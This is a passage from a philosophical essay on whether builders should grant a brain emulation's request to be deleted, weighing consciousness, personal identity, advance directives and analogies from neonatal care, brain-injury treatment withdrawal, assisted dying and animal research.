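An unconscious emulation could say it is in agony without feeling anything, because its copy of the circuits that made the donor say "this hurts" could still produce those words. The request to be deleted is therefore poor evidence on its own that the emulation is conscious, since its builders would expect a faithful copy to make the same request whether or not it was conscious.

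Doubt about consciousness can also affect p, depending on where the doubt comes from. Someone who thinks that only living neurons can feel has the same doubt about every emulation, however accurate, and this doubt cancels out. An engineer who finds that the scan lost detail in several regions has a doubt about this particular emulation. The damage may make it less likely to feel anything and also make its words less reliable.

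Suppose there is a 40% chance that the emulation is faithful, in which case it is conscious and its request has an 80% chance of being sound. Otherwise it is badly distorted and has a 20% chance of being conscious, and even if it is conscious, its request has only a 30% chance of being sound. Averaging over the two cases gives a p of 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.55 the builders would refuse.

But a distorted emulation is usually not conscious, in which case neither error harms anyone. The chance that the emulation is conscious is 52%, with 40 points from the possibility that it is faithful and 12 from the possibility that it is distorted. If it is conscious, there is a 68% chance that the request is sound, so the builders should grant it. If they had ignored the doubt about consciousness, they would have refused because of possible faults that would probably have left nobody to protect.

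The builders can look for better evidence than the emulation's request. McClelland proposes asking whether an AI's states would feel good or bad if it were conscious, and compares this with asking whether sharks see colour. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can say they have no colour experiences without deciding whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI with no states that would feel good or bad cannot be suffering, whether or not it is conscious.

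McClelland recommends this test for deciding which systems to create, and would avoid building any with states that would feel bad if the system were conscious. He thinks the test hardly improves precautions towards AI that already exists. If it finds such states, people still have to ask how likely the system is to be conscious before they spend resources protecting it.

His test may be more useful for a deletion request than for those precautions. Where the cancelling argument holds, the builders need to know what the emulation's existence would be like if it were conscious, not how likely it is to be conscious. They could compare activity in its pain circuits with recordings from humans in pain. Strong, constant activity would support a high S, while no activity would suggest that the fault is in the emulation's speech.

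This comparison works best for an emulation that closely resembles a normal brain. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma would spend much of her training in states far outside the human range, where neuroscience might be of little help. She might suffer in ways that no human can imagine. McClelland adds that bodily feelings play a central part in emotions such as joy and anger, and it is unclear what this means for a system without a body. Even if we could test perfectly how the emulation's states would feel, much of L would remain unknown, because L depends on how its life would go later.

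### Assuming the most

Sandberg advises treating an emulation as though it could have the same mental properties as the original, which is known as the principle of assuming the most. His reason, in Gizmodo's account of his talk, is that we might want to be safe rather than sorry. The principle gives clear guidance about a painful experiment on an emulated mouse, which researchers should treat as they would the same experiment on a living mouse.

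When an emulation asks to be deleted, the principle has the clear benefit of setting c at or near 1, which prevents the operators from deciding the case on electricity bills or research value because they doubt that the emulation is conscious. But it does not settle whether deletion or continuation is the harm. If the operators assume that the emulation can feel as much as the donor could and has as much at stake in its future as the donor had, both S and L are large.

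The principle can even prolong suffering. In the example where the emulation may be a full person or a mere sufferer, assuming the most means treating it as a full person, which raises the threshold from 0.82 back to 0.90. If p is 0.85, builders who follow the principle refuse a request they would have granted on their own credences. If the emulation is in fact a mere sufferer, it then stays in pain to protect a future in which it has no stake.

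Builders also need to be careful about which mental properties they assume. Assuming that the emulation can feel as the donor felt guards against ignoring its pain, but assuming that it can reason as well as the donor did would raise p and make deletion easier to justify, even though the scan may have damaged that ability. Evidence about the particular emulation has to override the principle, or builders will treat a damaged mind as competent to choose its own death.

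Discussing Emma's case, Bradley and Saad argue that destroying a person normally wrongs that person seriously. They reject the excuse of self-defence because many of the copies that OpenMind destroys are too confused to threaten anyone, and OpenMind itself created any danger the later ones pose. The company's most promising defence is that its other mistreatment of Emma has made continued existence worse for her than destruction. Bradley and Saad add that this defence cannot answer all the charges against OpenMind, since it relies on harm the company has done. Similarly, deletion may now be the best thing the builders in the invented case can do for the emulation, but they may still have wronged it by creating it.

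Emma never asks to be deleted, so Bradley and Saad do not weigh a request like the one in the invented case, but they do discuss consent. They distrust consent that a company has engineered by shaping a mind's values, and they want stronger evidence of informed consent for a serious harm that mainly benefits somebody else. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger calls for a higher standard than routine treatment. Deletion is supposed to benefit the emulation that asks for it, so this reason for extra caution is weak unless the builders shaped the wish or would profit from granting it.

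### Patients who may be aware

Doctors face a related doubt about patients who survive a severe brain injury but do not respond to anyone. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Bodien and colleagues asked such patients to imagine an activity, like opening and closing a hand, and used functional MRI, EEG or both to look for matching brain activity. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) produced matching brain activity.

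The same tests detected a response in only 43 (38%) of another 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

In *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (2009), Kahane and Savulescu argue that finding consciousness in a brain-damaged patient might strengthen the reasons for letting the patient die, though many people would take it as a strong reason to keep the patient alive. A patient who feels nothing cannot suffer from being kept alive, but an aware patient may be in pain, or may lie for years unable to speak or move. Kahane and Savulescu add that the reasons for letting the patient die might be stronger still if the patient can think well enough to understand the situation.

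Something similar can happen with an emulation that is useful for research. Suppose p is 0.70 and keeping it running benefits other people by 0.1. When c is 0.05, the threshold is 0.73 and the builders should refuse the request. If new evidence that the emulation is conscious raises c to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.56 and they should grant it, because its own suffering now outweighs its usefulness. If the emulation were a burden to other people instead, the same evidence would raise the threshold from 0.36 to 0.53. The builders should then delete it either way if p is 0.70, but if p is 0.45, the evidence would change the answer from deleting it to keeping it.

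The medical tests used on unresponsive patients would not help much with an emulation. Such a patient has a human brain, and doctors want to know whether enough of it still works. When the right activity appears, they can use what they know about other human brains to interpret it. A working emulation would produce the same activity by design, whether or not it felt anything. The result could show that the scan had captured certain circuits, but not that running those circuits on a computer produces experience.

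L. Syd M. Johnson, in *Inference and Inductive Risk in Disorders of Consciousness* (2016), examines what follows when doctors draw the wrong conclusion about such patients. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when evidence does not settle a question. Because of this risk, how much evidence to require depends partly on the consequences of each possible mistake. A doctor who calls a patient unaware has decided, at least implicitly, how much doubt is acceptable.

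The same is true of a panel that certifies an emulation as "not conscious". If the panel is 95% sure and everyone else treats the certificate as settling the matter, c drops from 0.05 to zero and the emulation's interests no longer count in the decision. With an S of 500 and an L of 600, this ignores an expected harm equivalent to 25 or 30 years in full health. The panel should report the 5% instead, so that whoever decides on the request can take it into account.

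## Does it matter whether the emulation is the donor?

The emulation in the invented case says it is the donor. It remembers the donor's childhood, the diagnosis and the morning of the scan. Even if it is conscious, it may be wrong about who it is. It could be the donor, who lost consciousness before the scan and woke up in a computer, or a new person, six weeks old, with the donor's memories. Or its mental life could be so disconnected from one hour to the next that it is not a lasting person at all.

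Whether the emulation is the donor matters little for L and S, although deletion may seem much graver if it would end the donor's life rather than the life of someone who has existed for six weeks. It matters more if the donor left instructions.

### Would the donor survive the scan?

Theories of personal identity differ over what a person needs to survive, and Chalmers (2014) applies the main ones to emulations in *Mind Uploading*. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. The scan in the invented case destroyed the brain, so on these theories the donor is dead. Psychological theories require continuity of memory, belief and character, which a good emulation would provide. The philosopher Eric Olson notes that much of the hope of surviving as an emulation depends on assuming that psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person.

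Chalmers gives an argument for each side. In the argument that the emulation is not the donor, a machine scans Dave without harming him. The man who gets up from the scanner, BioDave, is surely Dave, and the emulation, DigiDave, seems to be a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain would have made the emulation Dave.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he appears to survive all hundred. Making the replacements over hours or seconds does not obviously change that, and a scan that destroys the brain all at once is the limiting case of this faster replacement. Chalmers leans towards the view that the person would survive, but he would still hesitate before such a scan.

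Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, DigiDave is a copy if BioDave still exists, and Dave himself if not. Some people find it unacceptable that someone's survival could depend on what else exists.

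Michael Cerullo defends branching identity, which removes that dependence by allowing one person to continue as two. He defines a person as continuing in any active successor that has at least half of their psychological structure. The threshold of one half comes from patients who seem to remain themselves after losing one hemisphere of the brain. BioDave and DigiDave are then both continuations of Dave. But if both are identical to Dave, they should be identical to each other, yet they soon have different experiences and could even disagree.

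Derek Parfit avoided this difficulty by arguing that identity is not what matters. When a person splits in two, neither successor is identical to the original, but both may have the psychological continuity that makes survival worth wanting. Chalmers considers this the best reply to the argument about BioDave. On Parfit's view, the builders should ask how strongly the emulation's memories and character connect it to the donor, rather than whether it is the donor.

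Asking the emulation would not settle the matter, because it would feel like the donor and remember the donor's past whether or not it was the donor. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, argues that what we care about is whether future experiences will be ours, and that nobody knows what makes an experience belong to one person and not another. Kent adds that science might one day find a new fact that many people think is relevant to identity, as genetics did for fatherhood.

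A working emulation might also fail to continue anyone's mind. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) reports that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguish two levels of success. The lower requires activity characteristic of one particular brain, and the higher requires that the original mind continue. A badly damaged emulation might reach neither.

### Whose suffering, and whose future?

S does not depend on whether the emulation is the donor, because whoever is running now is the one who suffers. Ten years of agony are as bad for a new person as for a donor who survived the scan. An unstable emulation can suffer too, as McMahan's torture example suggested.

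L measures the future that a mistaken deletion takes away, so it is the same size whether or not the emulation is the donor. If the donor survived the scan as the emulation, deletion would end a life of perhaps sixty years, but the loss would still be the ten good years ahead. If the donor died in the scan, someone else would lose those ten years, and deletion would do the donor no further harm.

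The same holds if we define death as the loss of information. *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016) argues that people die only when the information in their brain's connections is irreversibly lost. On that view, the donor in the invented case is still alive and would die when the builders erased the last copy. This makes the donor's death later, but no more years of life are lost.

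A new person does not count for less just because they are new. On McMahan's account, a newborn may have a weak interest in its future because so little connects it to its later self. A new emulation starts with an adult's memories, plans and character, and these connect it to its later self as strongly as they would have connected the donor to theirs, even though the donor acquired them. A short history might even count in the new person's favour, because some people think it is worse to die without having had any good life, and the new person has had only six weeks of agony while the donor had decades of life.

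Being a new person could still make the emulation's future worse. The donor's sister might decide it is a stranger, and the donor's home and savings might go to the heirs. Chalmers says it is natural to think that DigiDave lacks BioDave's claim to Dave's possessions and friends. If the emulation is lonely and poor as a result, its good years are worth less and its bad years are worse, so L falls and S rises. But these losses come from how other people treat the emulation, so better treatment could reduce them.

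If the scan spared the brain, the donor may still be alive. On the branching view or Parfit's, what mattered to the donor before the scan then continues in a living human, much as it would if a recent backup survived. The emulation still loses its own ten years, and the donor's years do not replace them. Chalmers similarly says that if someone kills me, my exact twin's survival may be some consolation, but I still die. A living donor can tell the builders a lot about what the emulation probably values, but has no more right to order its death than one twin has to order the other's.

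Instability does change L, as in the earlier example where weak connections to a later self halved it. Instability also weakens the request. If the self that asked on Monday is only weakly connected to the self that exists on Thursday, Monday's request is not consent to what happens on Thursday. The builders would then have to decide based only on the emulation's welfare.

### Can the donor decide in advance?

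Before the scan, the donor might have signed an instruction such as "delete it if it asks" or "never delete it". The closest human parallel is an advance directive, which tells doctors how to treat someone who can no longer decide. The legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how far directives should bind people who later develop dementia.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we respect people's choices. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. That gives little support to advance directives, because nobody is a good judge of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin prefers the answer that we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values. How a life ends is part of its shape, so an earlier decision keeps its authority after the person loses the capacity to make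 a new one. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but pleads for one when he needs it to live after an accident. If he is still competent, the plea is a new exercise of autonomy and cancels the refusal. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering to learn he had received blood, giving it would violate his autonomy. Dworkin accepts the harsh consequence that respecting the autonomy of patients with dementia can mean letting them die even though they now beg to live, but he allows that we may have other reasons to save them.

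Dresser thinks directives should have less power than this. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) cites research in which people overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being. People with dementia often adapt to lives they would once have rejected, and may forget the values behind their directives. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life.

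The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* also describes Dresser's earlier argument that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so past interests should not control it. Dworkin replies that some interests do not depend on the person experiencing their satisfaction. For example, a sailor who cared about a wooden boat still has an interest in its preservation after dying.

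In the dementia dispute, Dworkin's principle of precedent autonomy can hasten a death that Dresser would prevent. An instruction never to delete the emulation reverses their positions. If the emulation is the donor and has lost the capacity to run its own life, precedent autonomy favours following the instruction, even if the emulation is in agony. Dresser wants those who decide for a patient to reject options that would be painful or distressing to the patient now, which favours ignoring the instruction.

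Even on Dworkin's view, the donor's instruction may not apply. A competent emulation can revoke it by asking for deletion, as the competent Jehovah's Witness could. Dworkin also requires an actual past decision that considered the patient's present circumstances. A donor who wrote "never delete it" while picturing a healthy emulation made no decision about constant, incurable distress.

The dispute changes completely if the emulation is somebody else, because the emulation never agreed to the instruction, the scan or being run. It may remember signing the form, but the donor signed it. According to the encyclopedia, letting one person control another's affairs would clearly violate the second person's rights. Dworkin concedes that many of these arguments would fail if identity did not survive dementia. *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie, 2024) draws on Parfit to reach a similar conclusion,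 that a patient's earlier refusal of treatment is not self-determining if the patient loses psychological continuity.

Identity also affects how the builders should judge competence. Dworkin suggests that choices that radically contradict a patient's earlier values may show that the patient has lost the capacity for autonomy. If the emulation is the donor, and the donor had always strongly wanted to live, a sudden wish to die might be a sign of lost competence, although agony could explain it. A new person, however, is entitled to values that differ from the donor's.

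The donor's instruction can still be evidence of what a new person would want, because that person started with the donor's values. This evidence weakens as the emulation diverges from the donor over time, which Shores expects of any emulation of a particular mind. The donor also cannot consent for the new person by leaving an instruction to "delete it if it asks", so consent has to come from the emulation's own request.

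If an emulation is too damaged to be a person, the question becomes how much say the donor has over it. Buchanan and Brock hold that people have "something like a property right" over a nonperson that succeeds them, much as they can decide what happens to their corpse. The encyclopedia notes that extending such a right to conscious beings is controversial. It describes Jaworska's argument that the most vital interests of a conscious nonperson can outweigh even serious interests of the earlier person. Relief from constant agony is surely a vital interest.

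### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) uses doubt about survival in a well-known argument against becoming an emulation, comparing the choice to a bet. If the philosopher John Searle is right that computers only manipulate symbols and cannot think, people who replace their brains with emulations die. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right that computers can think, they survive with much greater powers. People who decline live either way. Agar concludes that it is irrational to replace one's brain unless one is certain that Searle is wrong.

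Agar thinks people should decline emulation if there is a 20% chance, or even a smaller one, that Searle is right. At 20%, accepting is the better bet only if the gain from success would be more than a quarter of the loss from death. A healthy person with 40 good years left would need to gain the equivalent of more than ten. Agar expects medicine to offer healthy people very long lives by the time emulation is possible, and doubts that they would care much about gaining further powers.

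Agar makes an exception for people who are already dying. If a donor has a month left, at half the value of full health, the gain need only exceed about four days. Gäb thinks such a person should probably accept, since there is nothing to lose. The invented case suggests the donor does have something to lose, because the emulation might be conscious, be the donor, and be in agony, which could be worse for the donor than dying of cancer. Neither Agar's bet nor Gäb's includes that outcome.

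In his reply, *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy argues that the principle of avoiding any action that might cause our death cannot guide anyone, because so many actions carry some risk of death. He also argues that Agar underrates the benefits. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the risk must be high enough to matter, not merely above zero. He then argued that it is high enough, because people should take seriously the possibility that equally informed and unbiased opponents are right.

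The builders might try to use Agar's wager against deletion, arguing that deletion might kill the donor. A post on IEET, a site on the ethics of technology, calls his argument a risk asymmetry argument, meaning that one option's possible harm is out of proportion to its possible benefit. Before the scan, a healthy person could avoid that harm by declining, but the builders have no similarly safe option.

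The reason for caution before the scan also disappears afterwards. Agar fears that the emulation will not be conscious. If it is not, then on many views neither error harms it. If it is conscious but is not the donor, the donor died in the scan and keeping the emulation running will not bring the donor back. That leaves only the choice between L and S for whoever is running now. Agar's advice to take opponents seriously still applies, but here it means that the builders should not treat identity as settled either way.

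### The invented case under each possibility

Suppose L is 6, S is 5 and p is 0.70, and the builders count violating a binding instruction as equal to losing two years in full health. If the instruction is never to delete, those two years count against granting the request, so the threshold becomes (6 + 2)/11. If the instruction is to delete on request, they count against refusing, so the threshold becomes (6 − 2)/11. For the unstable emulation, L is 3 and p is the probability that going on would be worse than ending.

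| Who the emulation is | No instruction | "Never delete it" | "Delete it if it asks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor, able to revoke the instruction | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The donor, unable to revoke it | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| A new person | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Too unstable to be a lasting person | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With p at 0.70, the builders should delete the emulation unless it is the donor, left an instruction never to delete it, and cannot revoke that instruction. If Buchanan and Brock are right about nonpersons, the same instruction would raise the threshold in the bottom row to 0.63, which is still below 0.70.

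Whether the emulation is the donor matters more when the evidence is weaker. If p were 0.45 and there were no instruction, the builders should refuse the request if the emulation is the donor or a new person, but delete it if it is unstable. If there were an instruction to delete on request, they should delete a donor who could not revoke it, but still refuse a new person.

The builders will rarely know which row applies. An instruction never to delete binds only if the emulation is the donor and cannot revoke it. When p is 0.70, the builders should refuse the request only if they are more than 85% sure that the instruction binds, and few people who have followed the debate about identity could be that sure. But if violating the instruction were as bad as losing five years, a chance of just over a third that it binds would be enough to justify refusing.

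These two judgements also affect each other. An emulation that cannot revoke the donor's instruction is probably also less able to make a sound request, so evidence that the instruction binds will often lower p. The builders might then have reason to refuse the request even if the donor had left no instruction.

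## How do medicine and research choose when either error would be grave?

Doctors who treat very premature babies or severe brain injuries may let someone die who would have recovered, or keep someone alive who would have been better off dying. Scientists who experiment on animals face a similar choice when an experiment ends. Each practice has a default, and researchers have estimated how often some of these defaults lead to the wrong decision.

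### Newborns with an uncertain prognosis

A baby born four months early may die whatever doctors do, grow up healthy, or survive with disabilities so severe that death might have been better. Nancy Rhoden's *Treating Baby Doe* (1986) compared how doctors in three countries dealt with this uncertainty. Swedish doctors tended to withhold treatment from the start if the statistics for similar babies were grim. American doctors increasingly treated any baby who might live, and continued until death was virtually certain. British doctors were more likely to begin treatment and then withdraw it if the baby seemed likely to die or to have severe brain damage. Rhoden's "least worst" strategy is to start treatment, gather data on the individual baby, and then reconsider.

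An invented example shows which errors doctors make under each strategy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 babies with a poor prognosis would do well if treated, and 700 would survive with lives worse than death. Doctors who go by the statistics let all 1,000 die. Doctors who wait for near certainty never give up on a baby who would have done well, but they recognise only 20% of the bad outcomes in time to withdraw treatment. Doctors who reassess each baby recognise 80% of the bad outcomes, but they wrongly give up on 10% of the babies who would have done well.

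| Strategy | Babies who die but would have done well | Babies who survive with lives worse than death |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by statistics | 300 | 0 |
| Wait for near certainty | 0 | 560 |
| Reassess each baby | 30 | 140 |

Let L be the harm to each baby in the middle column and S the harm to each baby in the right-hand column. Reassessment does the least harm whenever L is between about half of S and 14 times S. People who disagree considerably about how bad each error is could therefore agree on reassessment, as long as it is fairly accurate. If it were no more accurate than a coin toss, one of the other two strategies would always do less harm.

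Error rates are hard to establish because people disagree about which disabilities are worse than death. In *Harm and Uncertainty in Newborn Intensive Care*, Kipnis (2007) uses serious disability as a rough marker, assuming that if more babies survive with serious disabilities, more also survive with intolerable ones. In a US government report, 8% of babies under 1,000 grams survived in 1960, before newborn intensive care, and 2.3% survived with a serious disability. By the early 1980s, these figures were 52% and 10.4%. A later study in Cleveland suggests 72% and roughly 28%, though it measured disability differently. Intensive care made good outcomes more common, but it probably also increased the share of babies who survived with intolerable disabilities.

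The same government report estimated that giving modern intensive care to every baby under 1,500 grams would save 15,200 more normal children and about 2,200 more with serious disabilities. Kipnis objects that nobody has a clear way to judge whether such a ratio is acceptable. The threshold formula offers a way, but it requires comparing L with S. If all 2,200 had lives worse than death, treating no babies would be better than treating all of them only if S were more than about seven times L. If only a tenth did, and the rest had as much to lose by dying as the normal children, S would have to be more than 78 times L.

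Kipnis would not simply add up the expected harms. In one example, a harpooner could save a drowning crewmate by firing a line close to him, but the gun is inaccurate and the shot might kill him. Kipnis thinks the harpooner has no duty to fire. He thinks doctors likewise have no duty to override parents who refuse intensive care for their baby if treatment would make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. This leaves the choice with the parents and does not require anyone to let the baby die.

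According to *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate*, the philosopher and neonatologist Dominic Wilkinson goes further and would permit doctors to withdraw life support even from some babies whose lives would probably be slightly better than not living. He argues that letting a baby survive with a life not worth living may be worse than letting a baby die who would have had a restricted life. In the terms used for emulations, L is small for such a baby because the life is only just worth living, while S may be large.

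Defaults also differ between countries with similar medicine. The paediatrician John Lantos recalls a meeting a few years ago where experts reported that Sweden recommended resuscitating babies born from 22 weeks, Norway from 23 and Denmark from 24. They disagreed largely about whether too many survivors would have unacceptably severe disabilities. Swedish doctors had tended to withhold treatment early in Rhoden's comparison, but by the time of the meeting Sweden was the readiest of the three countries to start it.

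### How many patients with brain injuries die by mistake?

When doctors withdraw life support after a severe brain injury, nobody can observe how the patient would have fared with continued treatment. Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, estimated this from similar patients who stayed on treatment. The data came from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) reports a sample of 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres.

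Ninety of these patients died after doctors withdrew treatment, typically about five days after the injury. The researchers used a model to estimate each patient's chance of having treatment withdrawn, based on characteristics such as age and the severity of the injury. They were able to match 80 of the 90 with patients who had a similar estimated chance but had stayed on treatment.

Of the 56 matched patients followed for six months, 31 (55%) died despite continued treatment. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence, or more than 40% according to the press release. That is about 13% or 18% of all 56 patients. So perhaps one in six of the patients who died after withdrawal would have been at least partly independent six months after the injury. Recovery was much rarer among patients whose estimated chance of withdrawal was above 27%. None of them were even partly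 independent at six months, although two were living independently, with some limitations, by twelve months.

We can use these results to estimate how the two errors must compare for withdrawal to have been the better choice. The patients who died anyway barely affect the comparison, because withdrawal would have shortened their lives only slightly and continuing only prolonged their dying. To favour withdrawal, we can assume that every survivor who stayed severely disabled would have been better off dead. The odds in favour of withdrawal were then about 2.3 to 1 if 30% of survivors regained some independence, and 1.5 to 1 if 40% did. On average, withdrawal was then the better choice only if L was less than about twice S. But families may know what a particular patient would have wanted, which an average leaves out.

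A more serious weakness than the small numbers is that the researchers could match patients only on characteristics in the database. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because of something else they noticed, the matched patients may have been in better condition than the database showed, and the estimate would be too optimistic.

Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used simulated patients to test ways of estimating how many would have recovered if treatment had continued. The true figure was 27.5%. When withdrawal depended partly or wholly on an unmeasured characteristic, all three statistical methods they tried were biased. The best one overestimated recovery by about one percentage point, but the error could be larger if that characteristic mattered more than it did in the simulation. Assuming that everyone who died after withdrawal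 would have done badly usually underestimated recovery. Mass General Brigham warns that this assumption can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because deaths after withdrawal make doctors more pessimistic about later patients.

Other estimates depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. They judged that 64% had some chance of recovery, which is a much weaker claim than that 64% would have recovered. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, cites an estimate that 26% of patients whose treatment was withdrawn within 72 hours would have survived, and that 64% of those survivors, or about 17% of the whole group, would have recovered well. The 17% figure also comes from a study of cardiac arrest, so its closeness to the TRACK-TBI figure may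 be a coincidence.

Longer follow-up strengthens the case against withdrawing treatment early. *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), from the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, reports on more than 500 patients. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had regained at least partial independence by two years. The lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, says that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. Eagle also says that withdrawal is sometimes the right decision, and the study covered only one centre.

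### Treating first and stopping later

Doctors and families often decide early because they fear losing the chance to decide. In the first days after a brain injury, withdrawing a ventilator will probably let the patient die. Later the patient may breathe unaided but remain in a condition they would have found unacceptable. The family may then have to wait for an infection such as pneumonia and refuse treatment for it. Kipnis describes a similar "point of no return" for newborns, who may no longer need life support by the time doctors are sure of a bad outcome.

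Graham proposes changing the default over time. Doctors would treat aggressively at first, even when recovery seemed unlikely. Once it became clear that the patient would not recover to a level they would accept, the default would switch to stopping treatment. This would include tube feeding, so a patient who could breathe unaided would not be trapped in that condition.

This works only if doctors eventually stop treatment. *End of life care in the setting of extreme prematurity* reports that newborn units vary widely in how often they withhold or withdraw treatment, and that some people find stopping a treatment harder than not starting it. If doctors adopted only the first half of Graham's proposal, without later stopping treatment, fewer patients would die by mistake, but more would survive in conditions they would have rejected.

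How long the first stage should last depends on how quickly useful evidence arrives. *A network analysis of timing and conditions present at time of death* reports that 89% of the babies born at 22 weeks who died in intensive care died within 14 days, which suggests that doctors usually learn fairly soon how such a baby is responding. Some patients with brain injuries are still improving in the second year after the injury. A two-week trial of treatment might therefore be reasonable for a newborn but far too short for an adult with a brain injury.

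### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion in assisted dying

Unlike a newborn or a patient in a coma, a person seeking assisted dying can ask to die. In 2016 the Canadian government commissioned reviews of three difficult kinds of request, according to the Council of Canadian Academies' *Medical Assistance in Dying* (2018): those by mature minors, those made in advance, and those from people whose only medical condition is a mental disorder. An emulation's request is most like the last kind, because whatever causes the suffering may also have distorted the wish to die.

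In assisted dying, the two errors can be called over-inclusion, when someone who should not have qualified receives an assisted death, and under-inclusion, when someone who should have qualified does not receive one. The default is that the person lives unless the request meets the legal conditions. Both errors are hard to count. Following up people whose requests doctors refused could show how many were later glad of the refusal, but not whether a person who died had made a considered choice.

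These terms can describe rules as well as individual decisions, and a rule can have both faults at once. Suppose the builders grant only requests that an emulation has repeated every day for six months. An emulation with a permanent fault could easily pass, while one with a sound request might fail because distress sometimes left it unable to speak. Extending the period to a year would cause more mistaken refusals while preventing few mistaken deletions.

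### Why the default for laboratory animals is death

Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) on animal experiments, researchers should, as far as possible, avoid letting an animal die from an experiment, because it may suffer severely first. Instead, they should use a humane endpoint, which means watching for signs of approaching death and killing the animal before it suffers further.

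A similar rule applies when the experiment is over. Under Article 17, in *Chapter III Procedures*, a vet or another competent person decides whether to keep the animal alive, and must kill it if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain or distress. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, the rule implies that killing an animal that would have recovered is about as bad as leaving one in moderate pain.

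The directive also says that animals have intrinsic value, so this default does not assume that their lives are worthless. It calls for researchers to report how severely the animals actually suffered, rather than how severely they were expected to. Such reports could show how well researchers predict suffering, but not how many of the animals they killed would have recovered.

Several reasons could justify the opposite default for human patients, most obviously that people can usually say whether they want to go on living, so nobody has to infer it from their behaviour. This also applies to an emulation that can speak, but it isn't a reason to keep the emulation alive whatever it says. If the builders treat it differently from a mouse because it can express a considered wish, they have to take a considered wish to die seriously.

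McMahan's points about connections to a later self and respect for autonomous persons also distinguish humans from mice. Both points apply to an emulation that remembers the donor's life and makes plans, but less to a badly damaged one.

Trust is another reason, because people would be afraid to go to hospital if doctors could kill any patient who seemed likely to stay in pain. Mice have no such fear, but donors might, and they could refuse a scan if builders were free to delete troublesome emulations or to keep one in agony for years. The need for trust therefore supports clear limits on both errors.

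In *Humane killing*, the NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce and replace animal experiments, prefers the word "killing" to "euthanasia" because researchers do not always kill an animal for its own benefit. Builders who delete a failed emulation to free up a server should be equally plain about their reason.

The directive's upper limit on suffering is easier to apply to emulations than its default towards death. Its preamble says that the law should prohibit procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve. If an emulation may be a person, it should have at least this protection. The limit would rule out running an emulation in incurable agony because the data were useful, but it would not by itself require deletion, since the builders could comply by pausing the emulation.

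### The first human subject

In 1982 Barney Clark, who was dying of heart failure, received a permanent artificial heart at the University of Utah and lived for 112 days. In University of Utah Health's *First artificial heart 30 years later* (2012), one of his doctors describes the last day. Clark had been reading the newspaper, but an hour later he was unconscious and his blood pressure had dropped to zero. Doctors at the time declared death when the heart stopped, and Clark's heart depended on a machine. His wife was with him when the team agreed to turn off the pump.

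An emulation would depend on a machine even more completely, and its builders would face a harder decision than Clark's team did. Clark had already collapsed, whereas the emulation in the invented case is awake, talking and not about to die.

History News Network's *Hero or Victim?* reports that most bioethicists ultimately criticised what happened to Clark. Arthur Caplan thought the earlier animal experiments had not been conclusive enough to justify trying the heart in a human. George Annas called the consent form incomplete.

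The same two concerns apply before a first human scan. Successful animal emulations would give the builders some idea of which faults to expect, but not of how a human emulation would feel about its life. The donor should also know what the builders will do if the emulation suffers and asks them to stop. Even a complete consent form might not cover the emulation, since the donor may not be able to consent for a new person.

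### What carries over to an emulation

An emulation always needs the machine that runs it, so waiting does not risk trapping it the way waiting can trap a patient who stops needing life support. Builders who refuse a request this month can still grant it next month, so they have less reason than doctors to decide within days. Graham's plan of treating first and stopping later therefore suits emulations better than patients, provided the builders do not keep postponing the second stage.

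Delay could still harm an emulation more than it harms many patients. More than half of the matched patients in the TRACK-TBI study died within six months even though their treatment continued. An emulation in distress has no illness that will end its suffering, and it may run faster than a human brain, so the builders should set the length of the first stage in the emulation's subjective time.

The builders of the first human emulation also could not decide by statistics, as Swedish doctors once did, because they would have no records of similar cases. They would have to reassess the individual, using tests whose error rates nobody could know until several emulations had been through repair.

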